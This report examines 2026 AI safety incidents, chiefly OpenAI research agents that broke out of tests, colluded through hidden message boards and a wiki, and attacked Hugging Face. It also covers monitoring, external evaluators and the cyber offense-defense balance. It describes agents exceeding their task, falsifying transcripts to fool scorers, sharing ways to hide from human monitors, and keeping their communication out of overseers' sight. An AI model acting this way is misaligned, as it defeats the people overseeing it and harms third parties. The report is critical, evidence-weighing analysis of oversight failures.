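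The crackdown Ng feared had not happened when he spoke. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won’t work*, published two days after the panel, reported that the new US testing framework exempted open-weight models, although they arguably posed the greatest risks. A week later, Transformer's *America’s sloppiness could boost China’s AI race* reported that the White House planned to include open-weight models once they matched Mythos at hacking, so Ng's worry had some basis.

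Safety laws can also hurt open models unintentionally. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, citing OpenAI's incident, though their draft was dated eight days before OpenAI disclosed the incident. According to DeepLearning.AI's article, the bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. A developer can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded, so such a law could make it very difficult to release the strongest models openly.

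### The conflict over open-weight models

A Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, set off the summer's dispute. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) says Silicon Valley was alarmed when the model's performance approached that of the best American models. On 24 July, technology companies published a letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. It had more than 270 signatories by 3 August. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) says Nvidia's Jensen Huang led the effort, while Willison says Microsoft did. Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign.

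Nearly everyone in the argument had a stake in the outcome.

| Who | Position on open weights | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Against a ban; wants compulsory tests for capable models, open or closed | Sells access to closed models |
| OpenAI | Warned policymakers of the risks, then signed the letter | Sells closed models; has released an open one |
| Nvidia | Signed the letter | Sells chips to companies that run either kind |
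| Hugging Face | Signed the letter | Runs a website for sharing open models |
| Ng | Against a crackdown | Runs an AI education company and other AI ventures |
| Li | Rejects the choice between open and closed | Runs World Labs, an AI developer |

The AI Wire notes that one of Ng's companies handles sensitive data for banks. Such companies may prefer a model they can run on their own machines. Hinton has no AI company to protect, but his public reputation now depends partly on his warnings.

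WAV Group, Buntz, Egan and The Current don't report what Hinton thinks of open weights. The Toronto worm, which he used as an example at Ai4, is an argument for restricting them. But he also refused there to leave regulation to people like Musk and Zuckerberg, which suggests that he wouldn't want a few companies to control the technology.

The worm is the best evidence for restriction. Guan and colleagues ran it without using any company's service, so filters and account bans would not have stopped it. The letter's signatories admit that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace.

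They reply that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". OpenAI had provided an example three days earlier. The models that attacked Hugging Face were closed, and OpenAI itself was running them.

Hugging Face's experience supports the point about defenders. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that staff needed AI to analyse the records of the attack. The first models they tried blocked their requests because the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator submitting attack commands from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which did the job in hours rather than the usual days. They ran it on their own machines, which kept the stolen credentials from leaving the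 company.

Randolph Barr, the security chief at Cequence Security, made a similar point in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. He emphasised that the attacking agent had worked without restrictions while safeguards blocked the defenders. Barr was commenting on the incident, not on Hinton's forecast. Hugging Face said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Companies with closed models can also make exceptions, and OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives defenders special access. But defenders then depend on a company's permission, preferably obtained before an attack begins, and Ng objects to that kind of dependence.

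Amodei disputes the letter's assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where he fears that an attacker could quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defence took years to develop. He wants tests before release to settle such questions, and admits that testing would work only if it were global and included the Chinese government.

Open weights wouldn't remove concentrated power. Scott (2026) argues in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* that two industry letters that appear opposed lead to the same future. A hospital that downloads a model can keep running it without the developer, but still depends on large companies to train the next one.

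The White House's reported plan to cover only open-weight models that match Mythos's hacking ability resembles Li's idea of degrees. It would leave most open-weight models unrestricted, including the small 2025 model that the Toronto worm ran on. A threshold low enough to cover that model would almost certainly also cover GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face needed to investigate its own break-in. Under either threshold, people would still have the copies of the 2025 model they have already downloaded.

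## Whether the companies' safeguards bear out their assurances

OpenAI and Anthropic both defend their safeguards by arguing that the summer's break-ins happened in tests for which they had deliberately switched off protections that their public products have. If they are right, the incidents are poor evidence about the versions of ChatGPT and Claude that customers use.

### The companies' best case

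OpenAI gives the most detailed version of this defence in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post that accompanied its technical report on 26 August. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI found that this tendency "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. It also tried its auto-review system on records of the incident. In this system, a second AI model checks an agent's riskier actions before they go ahead, and it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions in the incident.

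OpenAI's other claim is about chain-of-thought monitoring, the automated reading of a model's written reasoning to detect bad behaviour. In July, OpenAI was using it on many of its training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on the tests that went wrong. OpenAI says its current system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

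METR gives this defence some outside support. It thinks OpenAI's classifiers, which are separate filters that detect and block dangerous requests or outputs, would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions, but it didn't test this.

Anthropic blamed the open internet connection on a misunderstanding with Irregular, but it had also run its tests without classifiers or its usual monitoring. It says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did, but it gives no measurements to support this.

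Most of what the companies say is plausible, but it is mainly a defence of their products. ChatGPT's safeguards did not protect Hugging Face, because the agents that attacked it weren't running in ChatGPT. Companies run their newest and least restricted models in tests, so outsiders need those tests to be safe as well. Product safeguards can also fail, as they did when a Chinese group misused Claude Code in 2025.

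### The warnings OpenAI missed

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on 10 August that OpenAI's staff had failed for weeks to notice their agents colluding. OpenAI's fuller account, published 16 days later, was more damaging because some staff had noticed. In its technical report, OpenAI describes four occasions when people or monitoring tools detected part of what was happening.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff learned | What followed |
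|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using the message board, and there was forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alarm still didn't know about the board |
| 27 June | Agents were probing the research network from an ExploitGym run and using the package store as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Someone had taken administrator control of the store | Staff rebuilt the store and resumed tests two days later |
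| 19 July | Someone was using the store's credentials in an unusual way | Staff began stopping the tests and traced the activity to their own agents |

OpenAI's handling of the 27 June alert, two weeks before the breach of Hugging Face, is the hardest to excuse. The monitoring tool worked, and responders correctly traced the activity to a particular test and understood that agents were using the store to communicate. OpenAI's main failure that day was in judgement and communication, which better detection alone would not have fixed.

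Anthropic's record differs from OpenAI's but isn't clearly better. Anthropic calls its review of old test runs proactive, and it did find the break-ins before anyone complained. But it began the review only after OpenAI's disclosure, about three months after the earliest of the three incidents it announced in July. The two victims it had reached by then hadn't noticed anything, so neither company could rely on the people its tests might harm to notice a break-in.

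Some safeguards at other organisations did work at the time. Hugging Face detected the intruders and locked them out. PyPI's security systems removed Claude's malicious package after about an hour, without detecting that an AI had written it.

In September, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI's agents had spent about two months using DseWiki, a largely dormant programming wiki, as another message board. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, counted more than 15,000 edits by agents, which traded tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted directions to a backup.

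OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, but that denial doesn't cover the executives. It also argued, correctly, that the AI industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents, but nothing prevented it from disclosing this one. The wiki case supports Hinton's advice better than the July incident does, because here the company apparently knew something unflattering and didn't volunteer it.

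### Tests made with hindsight

OpenAI's figures describe what its safeguards would have done. This is weaker evidence than a safeguard that worked during the incident, for several reasons.

OpenAI tested its monitoring on an attack it had already studied. It says it used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitor better at recognising the kinds of behaviour involved, but it doesn't say how much of that improvement is in the version it credits with the early page. Detecting a known attack is easier than detecting a new one, and OpenAI acknowledges that the next incident may look different.

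A monitor can also catch every real problem by raising the alarm constantly, and OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate with its claim. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the agents in a test of 20,000, staff would have 200 false alarms to check and might start ignoring alarms.

On 27 June, people received a real alert, understood much of it and let the test continue. Paging staff sooner would have protected Hugging Face only if they had responded differently in July.

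The agents in the old transcripts also weren't under this kind of monitoring. They worked hard to falsify records of their actions, but mostly didn't try to disguise their reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but suggests that they may not have expected the scorer to read it. Agents that expected their reasoning to be read might write less openly. According to Nolan, OpenAI has since found a substantial decline in how much the written reasoning of its next model, Astra, can reveal about misbehaviour. A monitor that would have caught the July agents might therefore miss the same conduct by a newer model.

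In the technical report, OpenAI attributes the hundredfold figure to "preliminary experiments", a qualification missing from the blog post. The wording "can drop" suggests a best result rather than an average, and OpenAI doesn't give the rate before or after. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and a hundredth of that is seven. Seven agents might never have organised themselves as the 700 did, but they could still do harm, because a single agent both found the exposed credentials and discovered the first way to extract files from Hugging Face's servers.

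Better evidence would be a case in which a monitor flagged a problem nobody knew about and staff stopped the run in time. OpenAI has described one case that comes close. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed in new ways during limited use inside the company, and that OpenAI paused access to it. The pause is to OpenAI's credit, but its tests before that internal use had missed the failures, so the case also counts against relying on such tests.

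### The METR and Redwood review

The review by METR and Redwood Research is the main outside check on OpenAI's account of what happened in July. OpenAI chose the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. At first it invited them for two days and gave them about 285 transcripts that its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a much fuller set. They talked at some length with nine OpenAI researchers but couldn't search the company's systems themselves.

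METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the material. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public. It allowed the investigators to print 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, and they paraphrased others. Their private report to OpenAI had more than 100 extracts. METR says it has marked every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

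The review found that agents had knowingly gone beyond their task, and that at least 20 per cent of them were clearly interested in tampering with their own transcripts. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. That is somewhat reassuring, because cheating on a test is less worrying than hiding from the staff who could shut the agents down. But agents on the German wiki, which the review didn't cover, were sharing ways to avoid human monitors. The review was limited to one week and one message board, so it could easily have missed such a pattern.

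The review did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards are adequate. Its scope also excluded the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation, its planned fixes and the takeover of part of its research network after 13 July. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their job. METR therefore did not confirm the hundredfold reduction or the early page.

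Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that OpenAI's terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. He compared it to investigating a plane crash after someone has destroyed the wreckage. That comparison is too harsh, since the investigators estimated that they eventually had over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, made the stronger objection that groups like METR have a reason to be gentle because they need a company's goodwill to get access again.

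METR acknowledges that it knew a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its findings. Hinton's point about vested interests also applies, in a weaker form, to the people checking the companies, because METR needs access to the models even though it doesn't profit from selling them.

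Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that by 26 August OpenAI still hadn't published the exact instructions it gave the agents. OpenAI's 37-page report also had no code, unlike Hugging Face's shorter account. Forlini notes that the messages OpenAI staff had shown at a security conference on 5 August were missing too, although OpenAI's blog post quotes several others. The instructions are the most important omission. METR confirms that they told the agents to use only the intended flaw, but without the full text outsiders can't judge whether clearer limits would have helped.

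Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, had asked for more than this. In July he urged OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI announced extensive changes, some of them expensive.

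- **The research model.** By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the model behind most of the attack. Four days later, staff found and shut down another version from the same family.
- **Training.** OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold.
- **Isolation.** It removed the package store from the research environment, moved risky work into stricter sandboxes and added separate network controls, so that one failure shouldn't be enough to let an agent out.
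- **Monitoring.** It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation.
- **Response.** After a severe alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
- **Model behaviour.** It is training models to ask for help or stop when a task is broken, and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

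The 30-minute rule is the best answer to what went wrong on 27 June because it makes stopping the default, but it still depends on people following it. When OpenAI published the report, it was still working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

Anthropic's announced changes were less specific. It promised continuous monitoring of test transcripts, better tools for investigating them and stricter checks on outside testing companies. It also said that checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped. Omitting such a basic precaution reflects badly on both Anthropic and Irregular.

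People disagree about whether measures like these can be enough. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, says basic engineering practices would have prevented OpenAI's incident. In her view, talking about models as if they had their own intentions lets the company avoid responsibility and makes its products look powerful. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

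Khlaaf is right about much of what happened. OpenAI let many of its agents share one set of credentials, left its monitors off and kept a test running after an alert. Her claim that good practice would certainly have been enough is harder to accept, because the agents also found several zero-days. Even a careful company can't patch a flaw it doesn't know about, though it can add more barriers in case one fails.

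OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" and took the events of July as evidence that, without proper safeguards, capable agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". That is almost exactly what Hinton and the press mean by rogue AI, so OpenAI has conceded part of his point. Its remaining assurance is that proper safeguards will prevent such actions, so it is important that someone other than OpenAI examine those safeguards.

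### The outside assessors

Before the incidents, companies cited outside testing as a reason for trust. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) said such assessments help validate safety claims and guard against blind spots. But METR (2026) needed approval of the text from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. On the same day, without METR's knowledge, agents were taking administrator control of OpenAI's package store.

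High ratings from outside groups did not guarantee safety either, because a company can run many evaluations and still run one of them unsafely. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published in July, ranked Anthropic first overall and OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing OpenAI's wide range of evaluations and its work with external testers.

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, explained the gap. Outside testers usually received a finished model shortly before release, but the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, and nobody could have found it by testing the finished model. Apollo concluded that evaluators need to work inside the companies, with the same access as employees. Apollo would gain work from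 that arrangement, but the dates of the July incident bear out its argument.

Anthropic took this step first, announcing employee-like access for METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that six METR staff have company equipment, desks and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require narrow redactions. Two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

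OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Each has an agreed subject. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says six of its staff will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine their own training or the controls on them. It will also examine whether a model's reasoning would reveal such attempts, which bears directly on the problem with Astra. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

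This is less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged about two months earlier, in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it breaks the pledge, but praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them. He thinks it may satisfy the weaker commitment in the voluntary pact that companies signed at the White House.

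METR's first reports from inside Anthropic, both published on 5 November, give an idea of what these arrangements can achieve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that the redactions affected important evidence and describe in general terms what was missing.

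The companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR was willing to disagree with Anthropic publicly, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold the company had set for itself. Readers who can't see the redacted evidence have to trust METR's judgement, but that is better than trusting only the company.

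Khlaaf rejects the argument that trade secrets justify tight limits on outsiders. She told a reporter, in remarks that the AI Now Institute republished, that inspectors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have intellectual property to protect. Governments can require access in those industries, whereas METR and the others are inside AI companies by invitation.

### What outsiders can check

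The best-confirmed part of OpenAI's account is what its agents did between 7 and 13 July, because METR read the transcripts. Outsiders are also beginning to check how good OpenAI's alignment tests are and whether its models' reasoning would reveal sabotage. Apollo's four-month project runs into 2027, so the public will have to wait for some of the results. METR can examine Anthropic's claims about risk more fully, although readers may not see all its reasons.

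Several other assurances still lack outside confirmation. METR didn't check the hundredfold reduction, the early page, OpenAI's training pause or its new isolation measures in its incident review, and network isolation isn't among the subjects Apollo and Transluce have announced. Anthropic's statement that its public safeguards would have stopped Claude is also unconfirmed. The training pause is easier to believe than the others because it cost OpenAI money and delayed its research, but the company had still started rolling out Astra by early September.

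Outsiders also can't tell whether they have heard about every incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. METR wants companies to track such cases systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Those researchers would be able to run the models and study the training data. When METR reviewed the Hugging Face attack, it could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the research model behind most of the attack, and how the behaviour arose in training was outside the review's scope.

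American law didn't require OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident, but European law may have. The EU's AI Act gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a serious incident, or two days for the most serious ones. The European Commission confirmed in September that it had received OpenAI's report on the wiki incident, but wouldn't tell reporters when it arrived. Two members of Congress also complained that OpenAI had refused to answer their questions about other incidents like the one involving Hugging Face, Nolan reports.

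At a hearing in New York in October, AI companies could not quantify the worst-case risk from their systems. Nobody has a reliable way to measure that risk, so their failure to do so isn't evidence of bad faith, but it limits what they can promise. OpenAI can show that a safeguard makes one kind of misbehaviour a hundred times rarer in a test, but it can't conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable without knowing how large the original risk was and how bad the worst outcome could be.

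The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could test some of the companies' assurances without their consent. It can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices and demand documents that a company wants to keep private.

That power suits Hinton's complaint well, because investigators can compare a company's public statements about its safeguards with its staff's internal messages. Unlike the embedded assessors, they don't need to stay on good terms with the company. But FTC investigations are usually confidential, so the public may learn little unless the agency brings a case or reaches a settlement.

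## Whether AI helps attackers more than defenders

Hinton gave the Ai4 audience one reason for expecting "nasty" cyberattacks, which was about security in general rather than AI. Egan reports that Hinton acknowledged defenders may have more resources, but said "the attacker only needs to be successful once", while the defender has to succeed every time.

This argument is older than today's AI, and by itself it can't explain why attacks would increase. AI strengthens the argument only if it lets attackers increase the number of attempts, or their success rate, faster than defenders can respond.

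### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose an attacker makes n attempts on a target, each attempt succeeds with probability p, and no attempt affects any other. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Number of attempts | Chance of at least one success |
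|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | about 10% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | about 63% |
| 0.05% | 1,000 | about 39% |
| 0.05% | 10,000 | about 99% |

If each attempted attack independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 1,000 attempts carry a 63 per cent risk of at least one breach. Defenders who halve the chance of success per attempt reduce that risk to 39 per cent, but it rises to 99 per cent if attackers then make ten times as many attempts. When the chance per attempt is this small, the overall risk depends almost entirely on that chance multiplied by the number of attempts, so defenders would have to cut the chance to a tenth to cancel out a tenfold increase in attempts. Attackers can make more attempts by copying an AI agent cheaply, but few companies could make their defences ten times better in a year.

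The model's weak point is its assumption that attempts are independent. If a thousand copies of an attack all rely on the same bug, they amount to roughly one attempt, because a single patch stops them all. If the thousand attempts are ten methods repeated a hundred times each, the chance of at least one success is about 1 per cent instead of 63. A defender who notices an early attempt can also block the attacker or fix the weakness, which lowers p for every later attempt.

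But the same dependence can hurt defenders, because when a thousand companies run the same program, an unnoticed flaw exposes all of them at once.

AI could make attack attempts more independent of one another. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) notes that today's mass attacks, such as worms, typically all fail or all succeed against a given target. It examines what would change if the attacking agents were creative enough to make each attempt different, or could learn from their failures. The Toronto worm already does some of this by trying another approach when one fails. Still, agents that run on the same model probably share many habits and blind spots, so a thousand of them count for fewer than a thousand independent attempts. Nobody seems to know how many fewer, which matters a great deal to Hinton's argument.

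### What an intruder has to get past

Breaking into one machine usually doesn't get an attacker what he wants. To steal customer records, he may also have to map the network, find a password, move to a second machine, gain administrator rights, locate the database and copy it, and he has to avoid detection at every step. If an intrusion takes 20 steps and each carries a 10 per cent chance of detection, only about 12 per cent of intrusions (0.9^20) finish undetected.

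This result depends on its assumptions as much as Hinton's does. If defenders use AI to raise the chance of detection at each step to 20 per cent, only about 1 per cent of intrusions would finish undetected. About 35 per cent would if detection stays at 10 per cent but attackers find a route with 10 steps instead of 20.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine reasons why attackers might have the advantage, such as "Attackers Only Need One Success", and nine why defenders might, such as "Attackers must penetrate all defenses". Lohn concludes that the field is too varied for one answer about which side AI will help. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an assessment by an international group of experts, also gives arguments for both sides and calls the future balance unclear.

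The two arguments are compatible. If 12 per cent of intrusions finish undetected, an attacker who makes ten independent intrusions has about a 72 per cent chance of finishing at least one undetected. But this assumes that the defender learns nothing from the intrusions it catches. A company is much safer than this figure suggests if it works out how each intruder got in and closes the gap, rather than merely restarting the affected machine.

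*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested the question by having AI agents attack and defend systems in live contests. It found no statistically significant difference between attackers' and defenders' success rates when a defence counted as successful only if the agent also kept its service running. This is evidence against the idea that attackers must always win, but it doesn't show that the sides were equal, since a test can miss a real difference. The contest also put both sides under the same constraints, while the paper lists ways in which real defenders are worse off. For example, an attacker can rerun a failed attempt with little consequence, but a hospital that installs a faulty fix may lose a system it needs for patients.

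Lennart Maschmeyer, who studies cybersecurity policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology, makes a stronger case for defenders in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*. He argues that AI is good at the fast, accurate detection defenders need but poor at the creativity and deception attackers need, so it makes attacks faster but not necessarily more effective. He cites Hugging Face, which detected OpenAI's agents with help from its own AI agents, partly because thousands of rapid actions are hard to miss.

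The Hugging Face case supports him less than he suggests. He writes that the company detected the intruders "almost instantly", but they had about two days on its servers before it locked them out, long enough to copy private code. Detection limited the damage, but in the 20-step calculation, an intrusion fails whenever someone notices it, even if the intruder has already taken the data.

Other organisations did worse, including two of Anthropic's victims, which had noticed nothing. In the formula, a company that doesn't monitor its network has a detection rate near zero at every step, so adding steps doesn't help it.

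The AISI case fits Maschmeyer's view of deception better, because the agent's invented identities failed to persuade the project's maintainer. But AISI notes that no technical barrier in place would have reliably stopped a more capable agent. AISI was also slow to detect the agents' unsanctioned actions, which ran from 25 to 28 July. It found them through general security monitoring, because it was not monitoring the test as it ran.

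One maintainer's caution doesn't show that maintainers in general would be safe. Suppose reviewers catch 95 per cent of malicious contributions. An agent that sends one to each of 100 projects would get about five accepted on average, and would have a better than 99 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted if the reviews are independent. Independence is a more reasonable assumption here because different people review each project. But GitHub can remove an agent's accounts across the site once anyone reports them.

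Lohn has since sounded more worried about detection. In an op-ed described in CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), he argued that "defense in depth" may break down against adaptive attackers working at large scale. This strategy puts several barriers in an intruder's way so that one failure isn't fatal. It works best when an attack that passes one barrier is likely to fail at the next, which is less likely if an agent can devise a new method for each barrier.

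### The cost of each victim

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that a shortage of skilled criminals has protected many badly defended companies. Most stages of an attack needed a trained person, many people with the right skills could earn a good living legally, and the police caught some of those who chose crime. A small company could neglect its security and stay safe because it wasn't worth a criminal's time.

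AI can make an attack profitable even when the target's defences haven't changed. Suppose an attack on a small firm has a 2 per cent chance of producing a $10,000 ransom, which makes it worth $200 on average. A criminal won't spend $1,000 of a skilled hacker's time on it, but he may well spend $50 on computing to have AI carry it out.

Guan and colleagues think a worm like theirs could also tailor its attack to each victim, as expensive human experts do, at no extra cost per infection. An attacker would still have to build the worm and risk arrest, but in the example above, any cost per victim below $200 is low enough to matter.

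### The race to patch

When a software maker publishes a fix, it also tells attackers that a flaw exists and often roughly where it is. Users are safe only if they install the fix before someone writes an attack. Murphy and Stone cite a 2017 study in which skilled researchers took about three weeks on average to turn a flaw into a working attack. At that speed, a company that installed updates within two weeks had a good chance of installing them in time.

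Guan and colleagues warn that a worm like theirs, which can turn a public advisory into an attack, could outpace many, if not most, organisations by acting within days of the advisory's publication. They didn't measure that delay, so "days" is a projection, but a plausible one because each of their runs lasted only a week.

Many companies would be vulnerable even if attackers moved more slowly. Murphy and Stone quote a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. In the same survey, 40 per cent had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and 19 per cent had given staff any security training in the past year.

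AI can also speed up defenders, but not equally at every stage. In a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI found 77 per cent of the flaws the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 61 per cent, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. If both figures are shares of all the planted flaws, about a fifth of those found were left unpatched. Writing a patch is often easier than putting it into use, because someone still has to check that it doesn't break anything, schedule the downtime and install it on every machine, including old ones whose makers may no longer support them.

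Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find and patch weaknesses. They also recommend dividing networks and requiring machines inside a network to prove their identity, as outside machines must. Both measures would slow a worm even when it can exploit an unpatched flaw.

### Giving defenders the strongest models first

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI tools for detecting software vulnerabilities may also help attackers exploit them, and it leaves open whether attackers or defenders benefit more. AI companies have responded by giving defenders access to their best cybersecurity models before other customers.

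In April 2026, Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview with a small group of partners, including Apple and Goldman Sachs, so that they could look for weaknesses in their systems. The programme was called Project Glasswing. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) reports that the model had completed a simulated 32-step attack that would typically take human professionals days.

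The restriction partly failed almost immediately. Jungco reports that members of a private online group that seeks out unreleased models got access through one of Anthropic's contractors, apparently on the same day as the partners. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the activity had gone beyond the contractor's systems. The group may have been just curious, but criminals or a foreign intelligence service could have used the same route.

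OpenAI took a similar approach with Astra. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that Astra had reached what OpenAI calls a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI planned to release the model widely but initially limit its most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers.

Restricted release gives defenders time, but how much this helps depends on who gets access. Apple and Goldman Sachs can afford excellent security teams, while a small hospital probably won't be invited and may have nobody to act on the results if it is. The hospital can still benefit indirectly, because when Apple fixes a flaw in its software, the fix reaches every device whose owner installs the update. But a partner's tests won't lead to fixes for programs that only the hospital uses, or for an old scanner that no longer gets updates.

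In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned of AI-powered attacks on advanced systems. "The timeline is not years, it is months," it said in a statement quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. The alliance told boards to check that their defences work in a real incident and to use AI deliberately for defence as well as efficiency.

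In late August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies published an open letter with a similar deadline. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that the signatories expected cheaper hacking to threaten hospitals and water treatment plants. They also thought AI could help defenders fix weaknesses that had built up over years, if defenders used what the letter called the "defenders' window", a phrase quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). Several signatories sell AI or security products, so they have a financial interest in urging people to buy protection, but the intelligence agencies had already given the same warning.

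Most of the practical advice is old. AISI recommends basic security measures, caution about code from strangers, and making the board responsible for security. It also tells organisations to sign up for the British government's free early-warning service and to require suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials, the government's basic security certificate. None of this requires a frontier model, so organisations that can't get one can still follow the advice, though many of them have failed to follow similar advice for years.

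### The cryptography findings

Cryptography protects online banking, private messages and software updates by relying on mathematical problems that are hard to solve without a secret key. RSA, one of the most widely used methods, depends on the difficulty of factoring a huge number into primes. A large enough quantum computer could do this, so governments have been preparing to replace RSA and similar methods with post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics. In 2026, AI models began to find weaknesses in both the old methods and some of the proposed new ones.

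The earliest case favoured defenders. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, describes how researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a post-quantum method for digital signatures. They also found a better attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected any system in use, and because HAWK was still only a candidate, people learned of its weakness before they relied on it. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at this work, since the world was choosing new methods anyway.

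The December findings are harder to judge. On 2 December, US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use, but that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. The National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies backed the government's advice the same day, according to Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

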